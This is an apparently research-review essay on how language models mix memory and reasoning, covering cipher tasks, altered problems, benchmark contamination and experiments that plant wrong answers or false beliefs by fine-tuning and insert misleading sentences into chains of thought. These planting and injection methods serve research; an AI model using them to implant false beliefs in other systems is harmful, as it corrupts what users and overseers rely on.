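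An even stricter test trains models on invented facts, so that no shortcut can exist. *Lessons from Studying Two Hop Latent Reasoning* describes an experiment that trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o this way. Without a chain of thought, the models completely failed to combine facts they had learned separately. The test may underestimate models, because a fact added late in training may be harder to use than one that appeared in many contexts.

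In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested models on real facts joined in unlikely ways, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Always guessing the most common answer to each type of question would have scored below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 17% correctly, or 31% with filler (the numbers 1 to 300) before the answer. The same filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60%. The Gemini figures carry a small risk of error because users can't fully switch off that model's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly.

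In the test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, combined still longer chains of facts without writing any steps. The failures of 2024 therefore can't have come from a fixed limit on what language models can do internally.

Small models still struggle to chain facts, even when the prompt contains them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used prompts that give three people's birth years, state that three others were born in the same years, and ask for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The best transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and most of this advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step lookup correctly when Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in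 the prompt and repeated them along with the question. Chaining facts inside a forward pass seems to emerge late and to need a great deal of training.

A model can store both facts and still fail to combine them, because the first must also reach the parts of the model that look up the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which a model retrieved the intermediate answer correctly but its later layers failed to use it. This failure makes more sense if computation consists of retrievals that have to happen in the right order within a limited number of layers than if retrieval and computation are separate routes.

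Even that order is in doubt for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with up to four steps in two older models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They used Patchscopes, which inserts an internal activation into a separate prompt and identifies the information in it from the text the model then writes. They recorded the earliest layer at which each intermediate or final answer became readable. The table gives the averages for Llama 3 on questions it answered correctly. They read the first intermediate answer from the last token of the question's subject, and the final answer from the last token of the question.

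| Steps in the question | First intermediate answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 |
| 3 | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 |
| 4 | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 |

In two-step questions, the intermediate result is readable before the final answer, as one would expect from a calculation, but in four-step questions the final answer is readable before the first intermediate result. Liu and colleagues explain this as broad recall in the early layers, where the question activates many related facts at once, followed by selection in the later layers. On this account, an early trace of the final answer is a tentative guess. When they disrupted the early recall, the probability of the correct answer fell, especially for longer questions and for the weaker model.

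The reversal needs more support, partly because readings from early layers are noisy. It persisted in Llama 3 after two kinds of filtering, but GPT-J's unfiltered averages on four-step questions show the first intermediate answer well ahead of the final one. Those averages are also unreliable, because GPT-J answered only 42 of the four-step questions correctly along with all their separate parts. If the reversal holds up, models may rely more on direct recall for long questions, even though these seem to need the most computation.

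### One direction between reasoning and recall

Other researchers have looked for a difference between reasoning and recall that holds across many tasks. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked GPT-4o to score exam questions from 0 to 1 by how much reasoning they required. They then recorded the residual stream of four small models at the end of each question, just before the answer begins, and computed

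*r* = (average activation for reasoning questions) − (average activation for memory questions).

The result is a direction in the space of the model's activations. It separated the two kinds of question across subjects, languages and answer formats. To test whether it also affects answers, the researchers replaced each activation *h* with

*h* + *α* · *r*.

A positive *α* moves the model towards the reasoning questions and a negative one towards the memory questions. Tuning *α* for each task raised Gemma2-9B's score from 29.2% to 44.7% on the exam questions that require reasoning, using a positive *α*, and from 37.5% to 50.1% on the memory questions, using a negative one. Other gains were much smaller. Mistral-7B improved by less than one point on the reasoning questions, and no model gained more than about four points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

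The most informative comparison used GSM-Symbolic, which takes problems from GSM8K and changes details such as the numbers. The steps stay the same, but a model can't have memorised the new answers. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered their scores more on the altered problems than on the originals, and a slight push in that direction raised scores on the originals a little. Hong and colleagues infer that the models had seen some of the originals in training and were partly recalling them. That would explain the pattern, but they did not check the training data.

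The direction is visible before the answer begins, but that does not establish selection, in which the model chooses a route and then follows it. The activations form a spectrum, and their position along the direction rose steadily with GPT-4o's scores, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.75 in the two models tested. Programming tasks fell near the middle. A model could also represent the kind of question without using that information to choose a process. The steering results show that the direction affects the output, but pushing activations along it may change several things at once, including the answer's length and form.

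Another method, from *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) by Jack Merullo and colleagues, sorts combinations of a model's weights by how sharply the model's average error rises when they change. If many kinds of text depend on a combination, changing it raises the average error sharply, and the error is said to have high curvature in that direction. If only a few memorised passages depend on it, the average error hardly changes and the curvature is low. Removing the low-curvature combinations should therefore impair recall of memorised text while sparing more general abilities.

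It damaged recall of memorised text and facts, but also arithmetic, while logical reasoning was more robust. The study places these abilities on a continuum between memorisation and generalisation. Arithmetic is hard to fit into a simple division between two routes. Hong and colleagues give (5 + 2) × 3 as a typical reasoning question, yet in the curvature test arithmetic resembles memory. Both can be right if a model works out what to do with the numbers and then uses memorised patterns to do it, as the lookup table for 6 + 9 suggests.

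### What a double dissociation can show

When damage to one part impairs task A and spares task B, the simplest explanation may be that A is harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second kind of damage that impairs B and spares A. Together, these results are called a double dissociation. Difficulty alone can't explain them, because A would have to be both harder and easier than B. The results for Llama-2-7b show a double dissociation between nonsense copying and translation.

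A graded mixture can produce the same result without separate routes for the two tasks. Suppose a model has 100 components, numbered 1 to 100. Each component adds support equal to its number to task A, and 101 minus its number to task B. Component 80 gives 80 units to A and 21 to B, and component 50 gives 50 to A and 51 to B. Every component helps with both tasks. The model succeeds at a task as long as it keeps at least 60% of the original support for that task.

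| Components removed | Support left for A | Support left for B |
|---|---|---|
| 76 to 100 | 56% | 94% |
| 1 to 25 | 94% | 56% |
| 38 to 62 | 75% | 75% |

The components form a smooth series with no boundary, but testing only the two ends produces a perfect double dissociation. Removing components from one end makes the model fail at A and succeed at B, and removing them from the other end does the reverse. Removing components from the middle would weaken performance on both tasks equally.

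Real arithmetic neurons seem to behave similarly. Nikankin and colleagues found that ablating the neurons for one pattern usually hurt sums that fit the pattern more than sums that didn't. One could probably find a double dissociation between sums with an even first number and sums with a total between 150 and 180, but few people would conclude that the model has a separate route for each.

Adjusting a single quantity can also produce opposite effects. In the steering experiments, raising *α* helped with mathematics problems and lowering it helped with memory questions. Both changes were along the same direction, so the result can't be evidence for two sets of parts, even though it resembles a double dissociation.

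If a model uses a graded mixture of retrieval and computation, most components should contribute something to both tasks, and performance should decline gradually as more of them are removed. Whether the model fails a question should depend on how much support for the answer remains, not on whether the question is classed as "memory" or "reasoning". The evidence from arithmetic fits these predictions well. If the routes were separate, most components would matter for one task and hardly at all for the other, and removing any part of one route would leave the other intact.

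By this standard, the case for two copying routes in the Llama models is fairly strong. Feucht and colleagues scored every head, not only those at the extremes, and found few if any that mattered much for both kinds of copying. The two kinds of head also attend to different places. The finding that nonsense copying needs the token heads is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose those heads for their effect on random tokens. The damage to translation from disabling the concept heads is stronger evidence, because they chose those heads for copying names, not for translating. The two routes look more mixed in Pythia.

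Another check is whether the components that matter for one task are enough to perform the other. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses this measure, called cross-task faithfulness, in addition to counting the components that two tasks share. Counting alone can mislead, because two tasks may share many components that do little for either, or only a few that both need. For example, the lookup entry for 6 + 9 would count as a single shared component, but without it the model can get both a sum and a journal's date wrong.

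## Which questions do models answer from memory?

Researchers can also look for retrieval without examining the model's internals, much as psychologists learn about reading from response times and from misread words such as PINT. How often a question or its answer appeared in the training text should matter little if a model computes its answers, but a model that retrieves them should do well on familiar questions and badly on unfamiliar ones.

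Frequency alone is a poor test of whether a model answers from memory, because familiar questions also tend to be easy. A model that gets 12 × 12 right and 4,738 × 6,291 wrong may have remembered the first product, or it may have computed both and had more chances to slip in the second. A better test is a conflict problem, in which memory and correct computation give different answers. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a schoolbook question about two cars that set off towards each other from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

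Changing the speeds to 63.7 and 71.9 km/h would be a weaker test. A model that failed might have relied on a stored answer, but it might also have used the right method and made a mistake with the decimals. When the cars drive apart, the question requires no arithmetic, so harder arithmetic can't explain why a model still answers 2.3 hours.

### Shift ciphers

A shift cipher offers another way to separate familiarity from ease. It replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, chose this task because its most familiar version is also its hardest. That version is a shift of 13, or rot-13, which is by far the most common on the internet. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) explains that puzzle forums use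 it for hints so that people don't read them by accident.

One can undo a shift of *n* by counting *n* letters back or 26 − *n* letters forward. The shorter way takes

min(*n*, 26 − *n*) steps per letter,

which is 1 for a shift of 25 and reaches its maximum, 13, for rot-13. A model that counts through the alphabet and sometimes slips should therefore do worst on rot-13, while a model that relies on memory should do best on it.

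The researchers also varied how probable the answer was. They made seven-letter strings and sorted them into five groups by the probability that GPT-2, an early language model, gave them. The most probable group contained words such as "shrines", and the least probable contained nonsense such as "xcbrouw". A model that leans towards likely text should do better on the most probable group, even though the letters in the least probable group are no harder to shift.

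GPT-4, the main model in the study, scored zero on most shifts when it had to answer immediately. It averaged 32% when the prompt showed it how to write the decoded letters one at a time. It could do the arithmetic, since it was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters.

Its results with letters showed all three influences. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and rose again as the shift approached 25, as expected if models can count in either direction but make errors along the way. Accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, where counting should have been hardest. At that shift, known as rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words but only 26% of the least probable strings. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

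To separate the influences statistically, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct answer from several factors at once:

log odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · (log probability of the answer) + *b*₂ · (frequency of the shift online) + *b*₃ · min(*n*, 26 − *n*) + *b*₄ · *n* + *b*₅ · (log probability of the coded text).

Every factor except the last had a reliable effect.

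GPT-4's final answers did not always match the letters it had just written. The table compares the two for rot-4, a rare shift, and for rot-13, with 100 strings in each column.

| | Rot-4, probable words | Rot-13, probable words | Rot-4, nonsense | Rot-13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written letters all correct | 26 | 16 | 21 | 16 |
| Final answer correct | 53 | 70 | 8 | 26 |
| Letters wrong, answer correct | 34 | 55 | 1 | 19 |
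| Letters correct, answer wrong | 7 | 1 | 14 | 9 |

Some of the mismatches occur because GPT-4 tends toward likely text. If the letters it writes out spell STAZ, it may answer STAY. This can correct a mistake when the right answer is a real word, but it can introduce one when the right answer is nonsense. For nonsense in rot-4, GPT-4 wrote the correct letters 21 times but then gave a wrong answer in 14 of those cases.

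GPT-4 corrected 19 nonsense strings in rot-13 and only one in rot-4, a difference that guessing a likely word can't explain. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for rot-13 the model has a second path, straight from the coded text to the answer, and weighs its result against the letters the model has written. This would make it a pooling model. The counts alone don't establish pooling, because they would look the same if memory sometimes took over completely. GPT-4 more probably learned small pieces, such as the pairs of letters that rot-13 swaps, than the whole decoding of a string like "xcbrouw".

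The jump at 13 may have a second cause. For shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 often counted the right number of letters in the wrong direction. With a shift of 13, both directions lead to the same letter, so this mistake has no effect. But the symmetry would only make the written letters more accurate, and most of GPT-4's successes on rot-13 came after it had written at least one letter incorrectly.

Writing out the letters still helped GPT-4. When the researchers told it to work through the steps but print an asterisk in place of each letter, its accuracy fell to about what it had been with no steps. A mostly correct string of letters evidently helped even when it contained a mistake.

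### Reasoning models on the same tasks

OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known model trained to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version on shift ciphers. It was more accurate than earlier models, but its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model also did better with likely answers when it had to reverse a list of words, decode Pig Latin or swap certain words in a sentence.

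o1 had much less trouble with unfamiliar versions of a task than earlier models did. It made acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately (99.9%) as from the first (100%). But it used far more tokens on the unusual version, just as people take longer over rare words that they read correctly. On ciphers, it did equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the answer was probable, and better with 13 when the answer was improbable. A task's rarity seems to have lowered accuracy only when the problem was already hard for another reason.

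Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, compared English words with nonsense again, using newer models. With a shift of 3, which is common in tutorials, GPT-4o decoded all the English texts but only 28% of the nonsense. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the English and 32% of the nonsense. When asked for a Python function as well as the answer, GPT-4o always wrote a function that worked, but the answer it gave alongside was often wrong.

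Two reasoning models had a different problem with nonsense. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, repeatedly flagged its own decodings as possible mistakes because they weren't English, and it ran out of tokens before settling on an answer. DeepSeek-R1 also flagged its decoding of the single example that Musawi and Lu tried, though it eventually decoded it correctly. When asked to encode the same text, it gave a wrong answer all five times. In these cases a preference for likely text affected the reasoning itself, because the models treated an unlikely result as a sign of a mistake, which would be sensible for most real messages.

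These results date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. They show that even when models of that time were trained to write long derivations, their answers still depended to some extent on what was familiar.

### Altered problems

Most tests of memory use problems closer to those in ordinary benchmarks than ciphers are. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH and had mathematically trained annotators write two new versions of each. A simple change, usually to the numbers, left the original method usable. A hard change altered about as little of the wording but made the original method fail. Both changes gave the problem a new answer. The table gives the scores of four of the 18 models tested, as the percentage of problems each solved.

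| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The simple changes made little difference to most models' scores, so stored answers can't account for much of their success on the originals. MetaMath-13B, an older model specialised in mathematics, was a clear exception. It solved 32% of the originals from MATH's training set, which developers are free to train on, but only 7% of the same problems after a simple change. It solved 5% of the originals from the test set.

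The larger drop after hard changes is more difficult to interpret because the new problems also require harder mathematics. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 errors from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memory, but these estimates are rough because the samples were so small.

In one of the problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The original task is to find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are in consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but now the second presenter must be in the middle. This is true of 2 of the 6 possible orders,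 so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12, but it got the problem right in 10 of 20 attempts.

In this example the model gave the original answer, but that was uncommon. For most models, fewer than a tenth of the errors on hard changes matched the answer to the original problem. More often, a model applied the original method where it no longer worked and got a new wrong number. It remembered the method but computed the answer, so a failure on an altered problem doesn't always mean that the model retrieved the answer.

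Showing models the original problem with its solution helped nearly all of them on versions with a simple change. On versions with a hard change, it led models to solve some problems they had missed but also to miss some they had solved, and for most models the net gain was under five percentage points.

Yan and colleagues avoided harder mathematics by altering puzzles and arithmetic problems at about primary-school level. They wrote 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, including the one about the cars. OpenAI's o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% and 23%. On the altered problems, models that reasoned at length did no better than the best models that didn't.

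A model might have treated the change as a typo and answered the original problem instead. To test this, the researchers added a note telling the model that the problems were correct and to take them literally. The note raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26%. Treating the changes as typos therefore explains part of o1's failure but not most of it.

The models did worst on 32 altered problems that had no solution. DeepSeek-R1 recognised only 3% of these as unsolvable and o1 only 14%. With the note and one worked example of an unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 improved from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached 11%. Many of these errors may come more from a learned expectation that every problem has an answer than from memory of a particular puzzle.

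Newer models still make such mistakes, at least when they answer without extended reasoning. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and altered copies of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered copy he rides out on Monday, which needs no special explanation because Monday is three days after Friday.

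The models solved 84.9% of the riddles but only 50.7% of the altered copies. Of their errors on the copies, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and took most of the copies literally. A hundred people did better on the copies, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the riddles.

The comparison with people is less informative than it looks because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so those who remained had little to recall. Someone who knew the cowboy riddle might also answer "Friday is the horse" even when the cowboy leaves on Monday. The question "How is that possible?" also encourages people to look for a trick, though most participants resisted doing so.

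To test separately for memory, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every riddle and asked for the rest word for word. Models that remembered more riddles also solved more of them, but stronger models might do both better without relying on memory. The comparison between individual riddles is stronger evidence. When a model remembered a riddle better, its odds of solving that riddle were higher (an odds ratio of 1.43) and its odds of solving the altered copy were lower (0.76), whereas general ability should have helped with both.

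### Contaminated benchmarks

The same kind of check can show whether a benchmark is contaminated, meaning that its questions were in a model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a widely used selection from MATH. Given only this much, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

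Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the truncated questions from the 2024 edition of AIME but none from the 2025 edition, which took place after the model's release. It also completed none of a set of problems released in May 2025, and it answered only 2% of them correctly from the truncated text. The drop on newer questions suggests that the model was not just guessing how the 2024 questions would end, as a good mathematician might.

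Contamination may explain why reinforcement learning improved Qwen models on MATH-500 even when it rewarded answers at random, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Several groups had reported this result, and Wu and colleagues reproduced it. Some of the improvement came from learning the expected answer format, since even before this training the model scored much higher when the researchers left out the chat formatting around each question.

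Random rewards can also strengthen whatever the model already prefers. The training method they used, GRPO, compares a token's new probability with its old one:

*r* = new probability / old probability.

Clipping is meant to keep *r*, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, between 0.8 and 1.2. When rewards are random, the average push on a token is zero inside these limits, upward below them and downward above them. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can cross either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6, so the pushes tend to cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token never receives a downward push on average. If a model has memorised an answer, its tokens already have high probabilities, and random rewards raise them further.

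To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues randomly generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for accurate answers steadily improved its performance on them, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards did not reliably improve it.

This supports the contamination account, but the two tests differ in other ways. The expressions often have long decimal answers, and the researchers rewarded near misses because the model rarely got one exactly right. A strong tendency to solve competition problems in a certain way could also have given the tokens in MATH-500 answers high probabilities. The truncated questions are better evidence of memory than the failure of random rewards on new arithmetic. The gains from accurate rewards also suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning, of the kind DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, can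 do more than bring out memorised answers.

### Memory inside a chain of thought

If a model answers a question from memory, writing out steps should help little. Results from 2024 roughly fit this pattern. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models, and found that a chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This has since changed with reasoning models. Gekhman and colleagues found that writing at length also helps these models recall facts.

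Working step by step can even interfere with recall. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo 2 13B, an open model with public training data, to capitalise book titles. It got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 26.7% when it worked step by step. Many of the titles were presumably in its training data, and the steps gave it more opportunities to make mistakes.

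Memory can also affect individual tokens within a calculation. In one example, OLMo 2 had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. It went through the items one by one and then wrongly wrote that the word was "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in its training data. Li and colleagues suspected that the model had continued a familiar phrase instead of counting.

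To measure this, they took the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at a given point and looked up how often each one followed the preceding words in the training data. Their score for local memorisation is

score = *ρ*(probabilities of the 20 tokens, frequencies of the 20 continuations),

where *ρ* is a rank correlation. It equals 1 if the model ranks the tokens exactly as the training data would, and it is near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The "5" in the pitanga example scored 0.81. Two similar scores use how often each token occurs alongside important words in the question, or in the answer so far. For the same "5", these were only 0.03 and 0.24.

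Li and colleagues then examined the first faulty step in each wrong answer. Depending on the task, the local score was the highest of the three for 44% to 67% of the wrong tokens. The scores also helped somewhat in finding errors, as the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token picked at random.

Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on unusual versions. This pattern would be expected if the model recalls the same familiar equations in both cases, and they stop fitting when the problem changes.

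But the scores are only correlations. A token can be common in a certain context because it is usually correct there, so a model that computed it would also get a high score. Showing that memory caused a token would require changing the training data or intervening on the model. The researchers also made problems unusual partly by using larger numbers, decimals and binary notation. OLMo 2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6%, but much of that fall may be due to harder arithmetic rather than missing memories.

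### Answers that no model could have stored

Some correct answers can't have come from memory because they did not exist when the model was trained. One is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

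Claude could still have recalled known theorems and techniques and combined them. It also had help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. The proof rules out retrieval of the whole answer, but it is little evidence of how much of each step came from memory. A model that can prove a new theorem might still say that the cowboy's horse is called Friday, because it has a stored answer to the familiar riddle but none to an open conjecture.

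## What happens when memory and the written derivation disagree?

An altered riddle puts memory in conflict with reasoning only if the model remembers the original. Researchers often have to infer whether it does, but they can avoid this problem by training the memory into the model themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, trained reasoning models to give wrong answers to questions they had been getting right, inserted misleading sentences into their chains of thought, or did both. They concluded that reasoning and retrieval operate at the same time and compete to determine the answer. This resembles a race model, though the experiments mostly recorded which answer the model gave, not which process finished first.

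### Two ways to change an answer

The researchers tested eleven open models with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters. Five were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers classed the other six, from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, as trained with reinforcement learning. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and three sets of science questions. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it had answered correctly.

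To interfere with reasoning, they saved the model's chain of thought, added a sentence such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is 'B'", and had the model answer again. To interfere with memory, they fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further, on a small set of questions paired with wrong answers and no derivations. For each question, they chose the wrong answer that the original model had scored highest, so it would be easy to plant. The fine-tuned model then wrote a new chain of thought and an answer in the usual way.

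Two rates measure the results:

*R* = share of questions on which the final answer matches the misleading sentence

*T* = share of questions on which the final answer matches the planted one.

The paper calls *R* the reasoning perturbation success rate and *T* the retrieval perturbation success rate. In a third test, the researchers gave the fine-tuned model a chain of thought with a misleading sentence that pointed to either the planted answer or a different wrong one.

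### Does a planted answer behave like a memory?

When the fine-tuned models had to complete "The correct answer is (" immediately, they gave the planted answer 87.5% to 97.5% of the time, depending on the subject. They gave it much less often after a chain of thought, with *T* ranging from 9.5% to 32% across four models on 400 questions without multiple-choice options. The two tests used different questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that writing a derivation usually overturns a planted answer.

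Written reasoning might override a naturally learned answer less easily than a planted one. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model that learned from answer-only training that the official language of Japan is Swedish. When asked about the home country of the author of the manga *Naruto*, the model recalled the planted fact, then wrote that the language is really Japanese and answered accordingly. Much of the model's other knowledge about Japan contradicts the planted fact, whereas other knowledge usually supports a fact learned in ordinary training.

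Planted facts can be more durable if the training supplies that support. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 generated documents describing a world in which a false claim was true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model used such claims in related tasks and usually defended them in debate, except when they contradicted basic science or history. Making a Qwen3 model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had little effect on its planted beliefs. Reasoning may therefore have overturned Wang and colleagues' planted answers so often because those answers were isolated, not because reasoning generally overrides memory. Even so, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations could distinguish all but the most plausible planted facts from true ones.

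Wang and colleagues checked their method by rewording the questions, and they report that the planted answers survived. The evidence is doubtful because the paper lists the same eleven percentages for the reworded questions as for the originals, and a copying error seems likely. Most of these percentages, such as 92.5%, are also impossible with the stated sample of 50 questions per subject.

On unrelated questions, accuracy with a chain of thought was 71.3% before the planting and 71.6% after it, so the training did not damage reasoning in general. Such damage was a risk, since Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *CRANE* that similar fine-tuning stopped Vision-R1, a model that reasons about images, from ever producing its reasoning in the expected format.

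The same check included a test without a chain of thought. Accuracy on it was only 26.1% before the planting, about what guessing among four options would give. Either the test failed to bring out what the model knew, or the model could retrieve very few of the answers directly. If the second explanation is right, the planting mostly created a retrieval route rather than redirecting an existing one.

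### What a misleading sentence measures

A model that follows the misleading sentence is responding to text in its chain of thought, but not necessarily to a derivation. The sentence gives no reason for the answer and appeals only to an expert, so the model may be deferring to authority, like someone who works out a sum correctly and then changes the answer because an expert disagrees. A high *R* therefore reflects suggestibility at least as much as reliance on reasoning.

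The position of the sentence made little difference. R1-Llama-8B, a distilled model, followed it on 60.2% of questions when it came at the beginning of the chain of thought and on 66.5% when it came at the end. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 23.3% and 25.3%. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models were not just following the most recent text. But R1-Llama-8B also often followed an unsupported suggestion even though its own derivation of the correct answer came afterwards.

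The paper first treats any value of *R* above zero as evidence that reasoning influences the answer, then treats a high value as a sign that the model has little confidence in its reasoning. The second interpretation seems better, but it makes *R* a poor measure of how strong the computation route is.

Changing the derivation is a more direct test. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses GPT-5 to make small edits, such as adding a negation, so that a chain of thought implies the opposite answer without stating it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) inserts plausible but false mathematical statements. A model that changes its answer after such an edit is at least responding to the content of an argument.

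A low *R* is also ambiguous, because the model may work out the problem again after reading the sentence. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shows how much this can matter. With its chain of thought removed, DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46.3% of the AIME 2025 problems when it could write freely, but none when it had to complete a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is".

### Two influences on one answer

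When the planted answer and the misleading sentence agreed, they changed more answers than either did alone. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the model becomes more confident when both routes lead to the same answer. But two attempts to change an answer should succeed more often than one even if they don't reinforce each other.

The results can be compared with two simple predictions. Suppose first that only one route decides each answer, as in a race or selection model, and that the interference doesn't affect which route that is. Planting can then change only the answers that memory decides, and the sentence can change only those that the chain of thought decides. These are separate cases, so together the two should succeed at a rate of

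*T* + *R*.

Suppose instead that any answer can be changed in either way, and that the two attempts succeed or fail independently. Together they should then succeed at a rate of

1 − (1 − *T*)(1 − *R*).

The table applies both formulas to the results on the 400 questions without multiple-choice options.

| Model | Planted answer alone (*T*) | Sentence alone (*R*) | Both, same answer | Predicted if one route decides | Predicted if independent |
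|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 56.3% | 65.2% | 88.3% | 70.3% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2% | 64.2% | 77.2% | 93.4% | 74.7% |
| Phi4-mini | 9.5% | 35.2% | 43.1% | 44.7% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 17.9% | 34.0% | 32.4% | 29.8% |

For the two distilled models, the observed rates fall far below the first prediction. Many of their answers must therefore have been changeable in either way, which is evidence against the simplest race and selection models. For the other two models, the two predictions are too close to tell apart. The second prediction is within about five percentage points of the observed rates for all four models, so explaining the results doesn't require any special reinforcement between the routes.

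These results do not establish pooling either, because a race could produce them if the interference changed how fast each route finished. Fine-tuning on a wrong answer can also change the chain of thought, so the two kinds of interference may not affect separate routes.

When the sentence and the planted answer disagreed, R1-Llama-8B followed the sentence on 45.8% of these questions and gave the planted answer on 18.1%. R1-Qwen-7B followed the sentence on only 12.1% and gave the planted answer on 55.2%. The R1-Qwen-7B result is odd because the sentence had the stronger influence when each acted alone, yet the planted answer's share nearly doubled when the two conflicted. None of the three architectures predicts this. In another of the group's tests of conflicting answers, the same model followed the sentence on 76.2% of questions and gave the planted answer on only 5.9%. The balance between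 the two influences seems to depend heavily on the questions or on details of the set-up.

### Subject, size and training

Both rates were lower for mathematics and logic than for other subjects, and both fell as models got larger. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning dominates in these cases. They suggest that models calculate answers to mathematical questions instead of recalling them, and can check each step against the others.

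*R* and *T* fall together, but if they measured a trade-off between two routes, one should rise as the other falls. A simpler explanation is that some answers are harder to change by any means. Suppose either kind of interference adds 2 points to the model's score for the correct answer's nearest rival. Both kinds will change the answer if the correct answer leads by 1 point, and neither will if it leads by 4. A larger model may have a bigger lead because it reasons better, remembers more, or both.

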